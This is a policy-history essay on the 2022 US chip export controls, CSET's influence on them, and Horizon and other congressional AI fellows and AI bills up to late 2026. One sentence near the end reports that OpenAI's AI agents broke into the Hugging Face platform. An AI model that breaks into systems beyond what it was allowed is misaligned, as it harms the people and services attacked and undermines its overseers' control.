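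CSET's advice was also more cautious than Davis's summary suggests. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) warned of serious risks to security if democracies lost their lead in AI, but emphasised that export controls require balancing interests carefully. CSET's summary of the brief mentions the danger of encouraging import substitution, in which a country replaces foreign goods with its own.

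Khan's 2021 paper, the fullest plan, recommends that the United States and its allies first try to slow the building of advanced chip factories in China. If that proved impossible, they could try to slow China's progress in designing chips. If either approach worked, China would still have to import its best chips, and they could decide which Chinese buyers to refuse.

He also compared limits for the equipment controls. A 45 nm limit was the strictest, but it would cut toolmakers off from a Chinese market he projected at $9.6 billion for 2021. A 16 nm limit would cut them off from only $1.1 billion, and China would struggle for years to make equipment for such chips. For the same work, chips just outside that limit would cost about five times as much to make and run as the best 5 nm chips. Khan thought limits of 28 nm or 16 nm would be "more sustainably effective" than 45 nm.

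Will Hunt, another CSET analyst, wrote a study of China's own equipment industry with Khan and Dahlia Peterson in March 2021. According to CSET, he also joined a public discussion of what the Bureau of Industry and Security should do next. In 2022, after Khan had gone to the White House, CSET published *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a brief on American toolmakers moving production abroad. One of its recommendations was to "avoid unilateral export controls" on chipmaking equipment. Ordinary controls would not stop an American company from supplying China from a factory in Singapore, and extending American law to cover foreign factories would encourage customers to redesign their products without American technology.

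Sullivan announced a tougher approach on 16 September, three weeks before the export controls, at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of the National Security Commission on AI. He rejected the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead, as Chhabra did at Brookings two weeks later, and said that the United States must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal summary of the rule, quotes the speech. Chhabra worked for Sullivan on this subject and may well have helped to write the speech, but that is a guess from his job title.

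### What Khan recommended and what Commerce did

| Subject | Khan's advice, January 2021 | The October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced factories | Presume to deny licences; 28 nm or 16 nm is a sustainable limit | Presumed denial for Chinese-owned factories at 16 or 14 nm and below |
| Cooperation with allies | Producing countries should act together or not at all | The United States acted alone, mainly on tools that only American companies made |
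| Lithography machines | The most important target, with Dutch and Japanese help | Left to further talks with the two governments |
| Allied companies' factories in China | Exempt them if they obey the controls on chips | Case-by-case licences |
| Repairs and know-how | Control technical data strictly, which would also prevent repairs | Americans need a licence to support advanced factories in any way |
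| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Control inputs to the best lithography machines | Control American parts for chipmaking equipment in general |
| AI chips | Keep selling for civilian use; refuse the military, supercomputer centres and human rights abusers | Presumed denial for every buyer in China |
| Foreign-made chips | Use American law over them "narrowly and judiciously" | Use it for all of the most powerful AI chips |
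| Cloud computing | Check large purchases | No general control |

Khan's advice on equipment closely matches the rules Commerce adopted. He recommended a presumption of denial because case-by-case licensing usually ended in approval, and Commerce adopted that presumption. The 16 nm limit also matches one of the two he preferred, but this is weaker evidence of his influence than it looks. Manufacturers switch from flat to three-dimensional transistors at about 16 nm, so a Commerce engineer who knew nothing of CSET could easily have chosen the same limit.

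The rule imposed the kind of broad controls on AI chips that Khan had warned against. He thought broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry, and he included a box in his paper explaining why civilian sales should continue. Commerce stopped sales of the best chips to everyone in China, including a Chinese company that wanted them for medical research and an American company with a data centre there.

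CSIS gives a plausible reason for this difference. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. The centres got them through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with Intel chips. The Chinese government also had a policy of sharing commercial technology with the military. Officials could reasonably conclude from this that a ban on sales to the military would work only if it covered civilian buyers too.

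The equipment controls then served a different purpose from the one Khan had proposed, though a comparison of the restricted goods alone would not show it. In his plan, China would be unable to make advanced chips and would therefore keep buying them from the United States and its allies. The rule barred China from buying the best chips, which gave it a strong reason to make its own, and the equipment controls were meant to prevent that.

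Khan may have changed his mind after he joined the government, where he could see intelligence that CSET could not. Or he may have argued for narrower chip controls and lost. In either case, he could still have had a large effect on the rest of the rule. But his 2021 paper is good evidence of his influence only on the equipment controls, because it favored narrower chip controls than the rule imposed.

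The decision to act alone creates a similar but smaller difficulty. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that the rule covered about 11 tools with no foreign competition. That limited the danger CSET had described, since ASML or the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron could not immediately take the business. But Rasser and Wolf thought foreign companies could produce substitutes for some of the tools within months.

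Estevez also said that allies kept asking the United States to have "skin in the game". Khan had used the same phrase in 2021, when he argued that the Dutch and Japanese would be more likely to restrict their own machines if Washington restricted American ones. The shared phrase is weak evidence that Khan's paper influenced officials, because it is a cliché and Estevez attributed the demand to the allies.

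### Would the rule have come without CSET?

Republican and Democratic administrations had both been moving towards tighter controls before Khan joined the government. A Commerce ban in 2018 almost put ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, out of business before President Trump lifted it. Bown (2021) describes in *The Missing Chips* how the administration also tried to cut off Huawei's supply of semiconductors, an approach Bown thought clumsy because so many chips were made outside the United States. Officials then extended American law to those foreign chips. By the end of 2020, they had already used the main legal tool of the 2022 rule, restricted China's top chipmaker and helped to keep ASML's best machine out of China.

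These were separate actions against particular companies, mostly for reasons specific to each one. The Huawei listing, for example, relied on the company's evasion of sanctions on Iran. The 2022 rule covered a whole industry in one country. That required turning the scattered precedents into a general policy, which Khan's paper attempted to do.

The National Security Commission on AI had some of the same ideas. Abdelhady writes in *Federal AI Panel May Guide New Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that the commission recommended unilateral and multilateral export controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware. Davis quotes its advice that the United States should stay "at least two generations ahead" of China in microelectronics. That aim is more modest than the one Sullivan announced in 2022, and very close to the approach he said the country had to abandon.

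Matheny sat on the commission while he was CSET's director, so its advice was not independent of CSET. Schmidt chaired it, and Davis counts him among the longtermists too. That label is doubtful because many people who worry about AI have no particular commitment to the far future. Schmidt also had a strong interest in competition with China, which longtermism is not needed to explain.

Other think tanks were also interested in chipmaking equipment. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), published in the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper, called for a new approach to exports of advanced technology. In a separate report on semiconductors, CNAS recommended working with allies to deepen controls on chipmaking equipment and its parts. CNAS also received money from Open Philanthropy, but its interest in China can be explained without that funding.

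Not all expert advice favoured a rule like this one. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020) wanted the United States to avoid unilateral controls and work with other chip-producing countries. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* predicted that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China. The administration therefore had respectable reasons to do less, so it is harder to treat the exact rule as inevitable.

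Specialists at the Commerce Department may have been responsible for much of the rule's detail. It amended five parts of a complicated body of regulation, and its use of controls on American workers surprised much of the industry. Khan had worked on export control law, but drafting such rules is routine work for career officials.

Some expertise on export controls was available without CSET. Kevin Wolf, for example, had worked on them long before CSET existed. He was assistant secretary of commerce for export administration from 2010 to 2017, and was already a well-known expert when he became a senior fellow at CSET in February 2022. Davis nonetheless presents him as one of the main advocates of restrictions to "emerge from CSET".

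Wolf was outside government when Commerce issued the rule. Two months later, he and Martijn Rasser of CNAS defended it in print, with reservations. Davis also points to Wolf's testimony from February 2023, which explained that the bureau had avoided a particular legal authority because it did not want to have to seek public comments first. Davis reads this as inside knowledge, but Wolf used to run the relevant part of Commerce and could probably have worked it out from the text.

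Some tightening of controls on Chinese chipmaking was therefore very likely in the early 2020s, whoever held Khan's post. The direct controls on AI chips are harder to explain this way. Bipartisan hostility to China explains why officials wanted to be tough, but not why they chose a limit based on connection speed, which picks out chips for training large AI models. In 2021 Khan had proposed monitoring and controlling a very similar group, the powerful data centre processors that make it affordable to train "cutting-edge AI systems". Few people in government were thinking about training in those terms, and several of them had come from CSET.

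The speed test may instead have come from concern about Chinese military supercomputers, which officials had worried about since at least 2015, as the Intel case shows. Chips in a supercomputer need fast connections whether the machine trains an AI model or simulates a nuclear explosion. The design of the test is still the best textual evidence that people who understood AI helped to write the rule.

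### What officials said about its origins

Estevez described the rule as "business as usual" for his bureau and as part of the China review he had announced to Congress in July. He had spent most of his career at the Defense Department, where he had been chief logistician, and he said Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had hired him partly for his national security outlook. He also said that Sullivan, Raimondo and the national security staff were all working on the negotiations with allies. In his account, Commerce wrote the rule, but the White House was closely involved.

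At Brookings a week before the rule, Chhabra spoke of "pretty broad consensus" about the central role of chipmaking equipment. He said it made no sense to restrict something that China could copy overnight or that a company in another country would supply instead. Khan had made both points in 2021, but they are obvious considerations for any export control, and Estevez also made the second.

Rasser and Wolf reported that White House officials had been discussing equipment with the Dutch and Japanese governments since President Biden's inauguration in January 2021. Khan joined the National Security Council about three months later, so he cannot have started the talks from inside. However, officials may have read his paper, which also came out in January 2021, and Chhabra may already have been in his post.

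Estevez and Chhabra both had reasons to tell the story in a certain way. Estevez was promoting a bureau that he joked nobody had heard of. Chhabra was preparing an audience for a controversial rule, so he had reason to call its premise a consensus. Neither had much reason to credit a junior colleague or an outside paper, so their remarks are weak evidence of who proposed what. Dated drafts and memos from the National Security Council would be much better evidence, but like the drafts of the 2023 executive order, they are presidential records and will stay closed for years.

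### Was this a victory for AI safety?

Even if Khan shaped the rule, it is unclear whether safety advocates got what they wanted, because officials justified the rule almost entirely by citing competition with China and its military.

Estevez said, "Our actions are purely about national security," and denied that the aim was to destroy China's economy. The rule refers to weapons design, military decision-making and the surveillance of citizens. Raimondo described semiconductors as "ground-zero" in the technological competition with China. None of these statements expresses concern about AI systems escaping their developers' control.

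The official reasons for the controls are only weak evidence of what individuals cared about. Commerce has to justify its export controls on national security or foreign policy grounds, so the text might have been the same even if some of the people behind it had been very worried about AI accidents.

Khan's writing shows a concern for safety. His 2021 paper proposed that companies report who was buying AI chips and how many. The United States and its allies could then restrict buyers who used AI for military purposes, or who developed it unsafely or unethically in ways that might start "a race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems". According to Davis, Khan also told the Senate in March 2021 that the United States should look for ways to work with China to avoid such races. Matheny had made a stronger statement about the risks from machine intelligence, calling it "hard to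 think of a topic more important than human survival".

But Khan presented the idea in a single box in a long paper that mostly concerned secure supplies, human rights and China's military, and he probably meant those arguments seriously too. People can support the same export control for several reasons, so it would be wrong to treat the idea in the box as the secret motive for the rest of the paper.

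The 2022 rule also fell short of a safety policy in Khan's sense, because he wanted to restrict buyers according to how they behaved. The rule barred a careful laboratory in Beijing from buying the best chips but set no limit on how many a reckless one in California could buy. It did not require anyone to test a model or report a training run.

Some people who worry about AI would have welcomed the October 2022 rule, because American companies that are well ahead can delay a model for more testing without a Chinese rival overtaking them. Others would have thought it dangerous, because a government that feels under attack may race harder and refuse to negotiate. Open Philanthropy had cited this second concern as a reason for launching CSET in 2019. The rule was a success for safety advocates only if the first group is right and the companies use their lead to be careful.

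The case is therefore better evidence that people from CSET influenced national security policy than that they promoted Open Philanthropy's priorities there. Critics who object to one donor having so much say over who advises the government can reasonably cite the rule, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the grants made AI safer.

### How the controls changed after 2022

Nvidia soon got around the limit of 600 gigabytes a second by making two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes a second but kept most of their computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security later judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to Allen and Goldston (2025) in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*.

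In October 2023 Commerce dropped the test of connection speed and added one based on a chip's computing power per unit of area. This change extended the controls to the A800, the H800 and some less powerful chips. Commerce also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through third parties. By then the Netherlands had agreed to restrict some of the older lithography machines, and Japan adopted its own controls. In December 2024 Commerce added advanced memory for AI chips and put 140 more companies on its restricted list, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

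The evidence on whether the controls worked is mixed. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40 per cent in November 2022, and many American engineers left their jobs in China's chip industry. But Chinese companies had stockpiled machines in advance, and smugglers handled orders of more than $100 million. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor, well beyond the 16 nm limit. SMIC had made the processor by using older lithography machines several times on each layer. Khan had wanted the Dutch and Japanese to withhold those machines, and he had expected China to get stuck at 7 nm without ASML's best ones. On this evidence the controls slowed China and made its chips more expensive, but did not stop its industry from advancing.

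The Biden administration's last large step on export controls, and its most ambitious, was a "diffusion" rule issued a week before it left office in January 2025. The rule would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. In May, before companies had to comply with the rule's main requirements, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it.

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. The administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip.

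By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

Selling to approved commercial customers is closer to Khan's 2021 advice than the Biden administration's ban was. But he wanted strict checks on military connections, and The New York Times reported that some approved buyers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. His views on chip sales may also have changed since 2021.

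His proposal on cloud computing took much longer to become policy. A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip can rent time on one in another country, so Khan suggested in January 2021 that governments check large cloud customers. The 2022 rule left this gap open. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) described it as still a serious weakness two years later, and warned that a clumsy fix could harm university research. According to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, a bipartisan bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given Commerce clearer authority to act. Commerce issued an interim rule on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026.

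The delay counts against the idea that former CSET staff could simply write their old papers into law. Khan's proposal made no progress for years, even while he worked at the National Security Council and later at Commerce. The main reason may be that he did not know which legal power would be best for it, as he had admitted in 2021.

Congress has since become the main source of pressure for tighter controls. In late 2026 lawmakers were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Some of the wording came from the AI OVERWATCH Act. Lau and colleagues write that the act's revised version would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most powerful chips or using them remotely. The campaign gained strength from allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer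 in Singapore, had helped to supply restricted chips to China.

This support makes it more likely that the United States would eventually have restricted AI chips even without CSET. It is weaker evidence that the government would have done so in 2022, because Commerce issued its rule almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas by 2026 every member of Congress had seen what large AI models could do. If Khan and his colleagues had an important effect on the chip controls, it was probably to make the government treat computing power for AI as a matter of national security earlier than it otherwise would have.

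## What congressional fellows worked on and what became law

The October 2022 chip rule and the 2023 executive order both came from the executive branch, which can act without a vote. Fellows in Congress have a harder job because even if a senator quickly introduces a fellow's proposal, the bill must still get through a committee and both chambers, and most bills never do.

### The offices that had Horizon fellows

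In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon named six congressional hosts of current or former Horizon fellows and asked each host about its fellow.

| Host in 2023 | What it told Politico |
|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico) | The AI fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff |
| Senator Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) | No reply |
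| Senator Todd Young (Republican, Indiana) | The fellow specialised in biosecurity, had little to do with AI policy and mostly helped with Young's seat on a biotechnology commission |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) | Would not say whether the fellow, who came from OpenAI, was working on licensing |
| House Science Committee | The AI fellow worked on the committee's AI priorities under its policy staff |
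| Senate Commerce Committee | The AI fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired the fellow |

Three of the six hosts, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, led the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, so they were about as well placed as any in Congress. Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. His evidence included an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among a fellow's tasks, but that job description does not show what anyone drafted.

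Open Philanthropy had already named two congressional fellows in its list of the first 15 fellows, who started in summer 2022. Max Katz, a physicist who had helped the Energy Department use its supercomputers while working at Nvidia, joined Heinrich's office to work on technology and energy and to support the Senate AI Caucus. Julia Pan, who had helped start-ups sell to the government, went to the Senate Commerce subcommittee on space and science. Both had applied in the first round, before Open Philanthropy listed alignment with its priorities as a criterion, so the congressional fellows in Bordelon's article probably did not all have to meet that criterion.

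President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, weeks after the first fellows arrived, so the Commerce Committee's fellow could have had little to do with passing it. The fellow probably worked mostly on how agencies were carrying it out.

These offices had other free help. By September 2023, Heinrich and Rounds had AI fellows from the AAAS group that technology companies had partly paid for, according to *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Akin. TechCongress says it has also placed fellows working on AI with Young (*Meet Evan DiPetrillo*) and Rounds (*January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*). Any of these people could have contributed to an AI bill from one of these senators, or his permanent staff could have done the work alone.

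In a later Horizon placement, Charlie Mlcek joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2025, straight from university. Horizon's current rules would send someone so junior to a think tank instead. He said in Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* that he wanted to promote American AI innovation and national security, and that he would be pitching members ideas for legislation, letters or hearings. He had written a final project on the implications of advanced AI. He had also knocked on doors for Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, which does not fit the critics' portrayal of Horizon.

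Three other hosts are known. The Washington Examiner names Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had a fellow in 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The call for applicants that Binghamton University reposted lists the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. That makes ten congressional hosts known by name, but the Examiner's total of 15 by late 2025 suggests the list is incomplete.

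Horizon told the Examiner that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". Wagstaff (2025), a fellow from outside Horizon who worked on AI for Senator Mark Kelly, described drawing up a list of ideas for legislation, getting Kelly's feedback and priorities, and then developing the ideas with a team. Kelly decided what to pursue, but he chose from a list his staff had given him. An idea that a fellow leaves off such a list is less likely to become a bill, and readers of the senator's bills can't tell what it was.

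### What these offices proposed

| Measure | Sponsors | Content | Horizon fellow's part | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to the defence bill, July 2023 | Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich, Young | Rewards for finding flaws in the Pentagon's AI; a study of weaknesses in military AI; reports on data sharing and on AI in finance | Unknown | The rewards and the study became law in December 2023 |
| Licensing framework, September 2023 | Blumenthal, Josh Hawley | Licences for advanced AI from an independent body; liability for harm; transparency | Unknown; the office would not say | Congress has passed no licensing law |
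| AI Advancement Act, October 2023 | Rounds, with Heinrich, Schumer and Young | The same rewards, and other AI tasks for the Pentagon | Unknown | The rewards became law through the defence act |
| Senate AI roadmap, May 2024 | Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich, Young | $32 billion a year for AI outside defence; support for a privacy law; possible changes to liability | Unknown; two fellows attended an earlier forum | Advice to committees, with no legal force |
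| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 and 2026 | Maria Cantwell, Young and others | A basis in law for the government's AI safety institute; test facilities; research prizes | Unknown | Passed committee in 2024, then stalled; sponsors revived it in February 2026 |
| AI provisions of the defence act for 2026 | Original sponsors unclear | A Pentagon committee on very advanced AI; assessments of military AI; security standards | None documented | Law since December 2025 |

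Congress drafts bills in private, so a researcher can't tell whether a fellow wrote half of a bill or never saw it.

The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* followed a series of closed forums with company heads and researchers. The two Horizon fellows photographed at the September 2023 forum worked for Rounds and Heinrich, but the fellows' priorities are hard to find in the roadmap. Its most prominent figure, at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, came from the final report of the National Security Commission on AI. Jason Matheny sat on that commission, but it would be odd to attribute a large increase in AI spending to people who fear AI.

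The senators also backed a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law", according to *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (2024), and acknowledged that the law on who pays for harm from AI might need updating. Deborah Raji had feared that the network would push aside privacy, among other subjects. The roadmap still included it, though endorsing a privacy law takes a senator much less time than the months of work a bill requires.

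The Future of AI Innovation Act was a better opportunity for safety advocates because it would have given a firmer legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, the small federal body that tested advanced models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* lists four Democrats or independents and three Republicans as the bill's leaders. Cantwell chaired the committee, which had already hired a former Horizon fellow. The bill also had broad industry support.

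The bill failed despite support from both parties and industry. Its sponsors hoped to attach it to the 2024 defence bill, but a few Republican senators blocked it, including Ted Cruz, who wrote to RAND that September about its role in the executive order. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that Cantwell and Young tried again in February 2026. By then the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* uses the new name.

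### What passed in the defence bills

Congress passes a defence authorisation act (NDAA) every year, so members attach proposals to it that would struggle to pass alone. DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA* describes the amendments that Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young added to the Senate's version in July 2023. The best known created a "bug bounty" programme, which rewards outside researchers for finding flaws in the Pentagon's AI. The House version had no such programme, according to DefenseScoop's *Compromise NDAA includes AI bug bounty program*, but negotiators kept it in the compromise bill.

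The bounty is the nearest thing to a traceable success for the offices with Horizon fellows, but the dates rule out a Horizon or AAAS fellow in Rounds's office as the source of the idea. Fox News reported in July 2023 that Rounds had worked on it for more than a year, so he must have started by the summer of 2022. The first Horizon fellows were just arriving then, and none of them went to his office. His AAAS fellow did not join until about the time the Senate voted. The Pentagon was already looking for a company to run a similar programme for finding bias in AI.

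A Horizon fellow almost certainly did not give Rounds the idea, but may have helped write the clause. Katz had been in Heinrich's office for a year when Heinrich co-sponsored it. A fellow's help would also have been useful in the autumn, when the Senate had to persuade the House to accept the programme. Rounds introduced it again that October as part of the AI Advancement Act, MeriTalk reported, perhaps to keep up the pressure. By then he had fellows from both Horizon and the AAAS.

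The final act included a prize competition for detecting and labelling AI-generated content, as well as guidance on bias, security and human oversight, according to AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*. The Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, welcomed the bounty and the competition in *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA* (2023). Both measures are modest and apply mainly to the Pentagon's own use of AI, so they do not require a company such as OpenAI to test a model before releasing it.

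The defence act for 2026 came closer to the concerns of people worried about catastrophe. Section 1535 orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported the plan when House and Senate negotiators published their compromise. The committee must forecast how AI might reach that level, propose ways to manage the risks and keep human judgement in decisions, and consider what rival countries might do with it.

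Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the committee will achieve much without pressure from Congress. The act gives it no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. By the end of June 2026, nothing public showed whether the Pentagon had created the committee by the April deadline.

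In March 2026, Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a briefing on the committee within 60 days and to suggest that the committee pay attention to competition with China. A letter like this can matter more than the original clause, because officials who expect questions are less likely to let the work lapse. A fellow might draft one in an afternoon. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow the year before, but nothing public connects the fellow to the letter or to section 1535.

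The act also covers AI testing and security. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. It defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that this could exclude a very powerful system with few users. Section 1513 leads to security standards for contractors. Section 6601 tells the National Security Agency to prepare guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other countries, according to Lawfare.

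RAND had been urging the government to protect AI models from theft since 2023, and the resemblance between its advice and the law could suggest the network's influence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that Eric Gastfriend co-founded, makes a more specific claim. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, ARI takes credit for helping section 1533 survive the final negotiations. Advocacy groups have a strong incentive to exaggerate their victories, but no one has published a claim this specific about a Horizon fellow.

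Outside the defence bills, Congress worked on quite different AI questions in the first half of 2025. Wagstaff's list of federal action includes the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans posting intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. It also includes about $1.4 billion for the Pentagon to use AI in shipbuilding, attack drones and other work, and $150 million for the Energy Department to develop AI models. The act responds to a present harm and the spending promotes AI, so if Horizon's fellows were trying to make Congress concentrate on extinction, they were having little success.

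### Licensing and the industry's answer

Licensing is the best test of the claim that the network controlled AI policy, because several of the network's leading figures wanted it and it would have restricted companies directly. Licensing looked possible when Blumenthal and Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate subcommittee for privacy, technology and the law, published their framework on 8 September 2023. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year.

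People in the network had argued for licensing. In June 2023 CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software. CSET cited this testimony when it discussed the framework. Matheny also recommended licensing to that committee. But Sam Altman had already proposed it to the senators' subcommittee in May, so a Horizon fellow in Blumenthal's office might have improved the plan without being the reason for it.

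More than three years later, Congress has not passed a licensing law. By early 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign against strict rules, with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that tough safety rules would let China overtake America.

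Several important members of Congress began to sound less worried. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu had called himself "freaked out" by the most advanced models and wanted regulation. By the spring of 2024 he was co-chair of the House task force on AI, and said he would need to know the specific threat or harm before he could legislate. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and thought his colleagues had become more realistic about AI. Young, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, said that people who learned more about the models grew more comfortable with what the government had already done.

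Industry may not have caused all of this. Lieu had expressed doubts about the warnings by the end of 2023, and Obernolte, a Republican with a background in computing, may never have liked licensing. Some members probably also noticed that another year had passed without a catastrophe. But the episode shows how easily a well-funded opponent can compete with a fellow's advice, even in an office where the fellow works.

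Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to totals cited by Transformer. That is about nine times what Horizon spent in 2024, and would pay for more than 300 mid-level fellows at Horizon's 2027 rates. The comparison is rough, because Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, competition and taxes, and the four companies often disagree. A fellow who works in a congressional office every day may also have more effect per dollar than a lobbyist who gets a half-hour meeting.

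If the network had taken over Washington, in the words of the headline on Bordelon's article, it should have been able to get a licensing law. Suppose a network in control of AI policy would have had a 70 per cent chance of getting one by now, and a powerless network a 1 per cent chance. Since there is no such law, the odds that the network is in control rather than powerless fall to less than a third of what they were.

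The lack of a law is almost no evidence against a smaller effect. If the network had made licensing five times as likely, raising its chance from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the law would still have failed 95 times out of 100. Fellows could also have affected which witnesses a committee called, how a bill defined an AI model, or whether a clause stayed in the defence bill. Kao and Ji's research on House staff suggests that aides have more influence on which bills a member introduces than on which bills the House passes, so one would expect most of a fellow's influence to be on the bills members introduce.

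### Congress at the end of 2026

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced models. They have also worked together on the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was rewriting in November. Lau and colleagues report that her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. It would override only those state AI laws that are weaker than its own rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

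Trahan has a privately funded fellow this year, Matthew McMillan, who came through TechCongress. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists his interests as data privacy, scams and competition between companies. No public evidence links him or any Horizon fellow to either proposal.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has been one of the most active members of Congress on AI safety. At the end of June 2026 he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irwin (2026) writes in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no other bill would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack. In July Moran co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which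 would require companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models. In October he was considering a bill from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer that borrowed from both of these bills. In November Jacobs and Beyer published an outline of an AI bill with Celeste Maloy, a Republican. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December.

Moran now plans to hire an AI fellow himself for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin found no other House member who had directly recruited a personal aide to work only on AI. Moran told her that every other office has someone who handles AI along with other subjects, and that he would have the fellow in addition to someone in that role. He is looking for candidates with experience in AI, policy research or national security.

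This is close to what Kevin Kosar had in mind when he asked why Congress does not hire its own experts. A fellow on Moran's staff would have no outside sponsor to please. Moran needs the help more than some members, because his seats on Ways and Means, Ethics and the China select committee do not give him access to the aides who draft major AI bills. The China committee has technology specialists but cannot send bills to the House floor.

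Moran introduced his incident-reporting bill months before he advertised the job, so his interest in AI predated the fellow. Horizon's hosts may also have been interested in AI before they took fellows. Heinrich was already active in the Senate AI Caucus when Katz arrived, and Rounds was probably already planning his bug bounty when he agreed to take a Horizon fellow.

Some organisations train congressional staff without sending them fellows. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration. It also helps to sponsor a network for more senior officials, with dinners, expert talks and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who leads the foundation's AI work, says that technical talent is especially scarce on the right. Participants keep their government jobs, so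 these programmes add no staff to an office and leave no record of an outside salary. They could still change what aides tell their bosses, but a count of placements would not capture that influence.

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries is due to become Speaker in January. He has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, though some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from them. In the Senate, Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and could replace Cruz as its chair, which would remove one obstacle to her bill on the federal AI institute.

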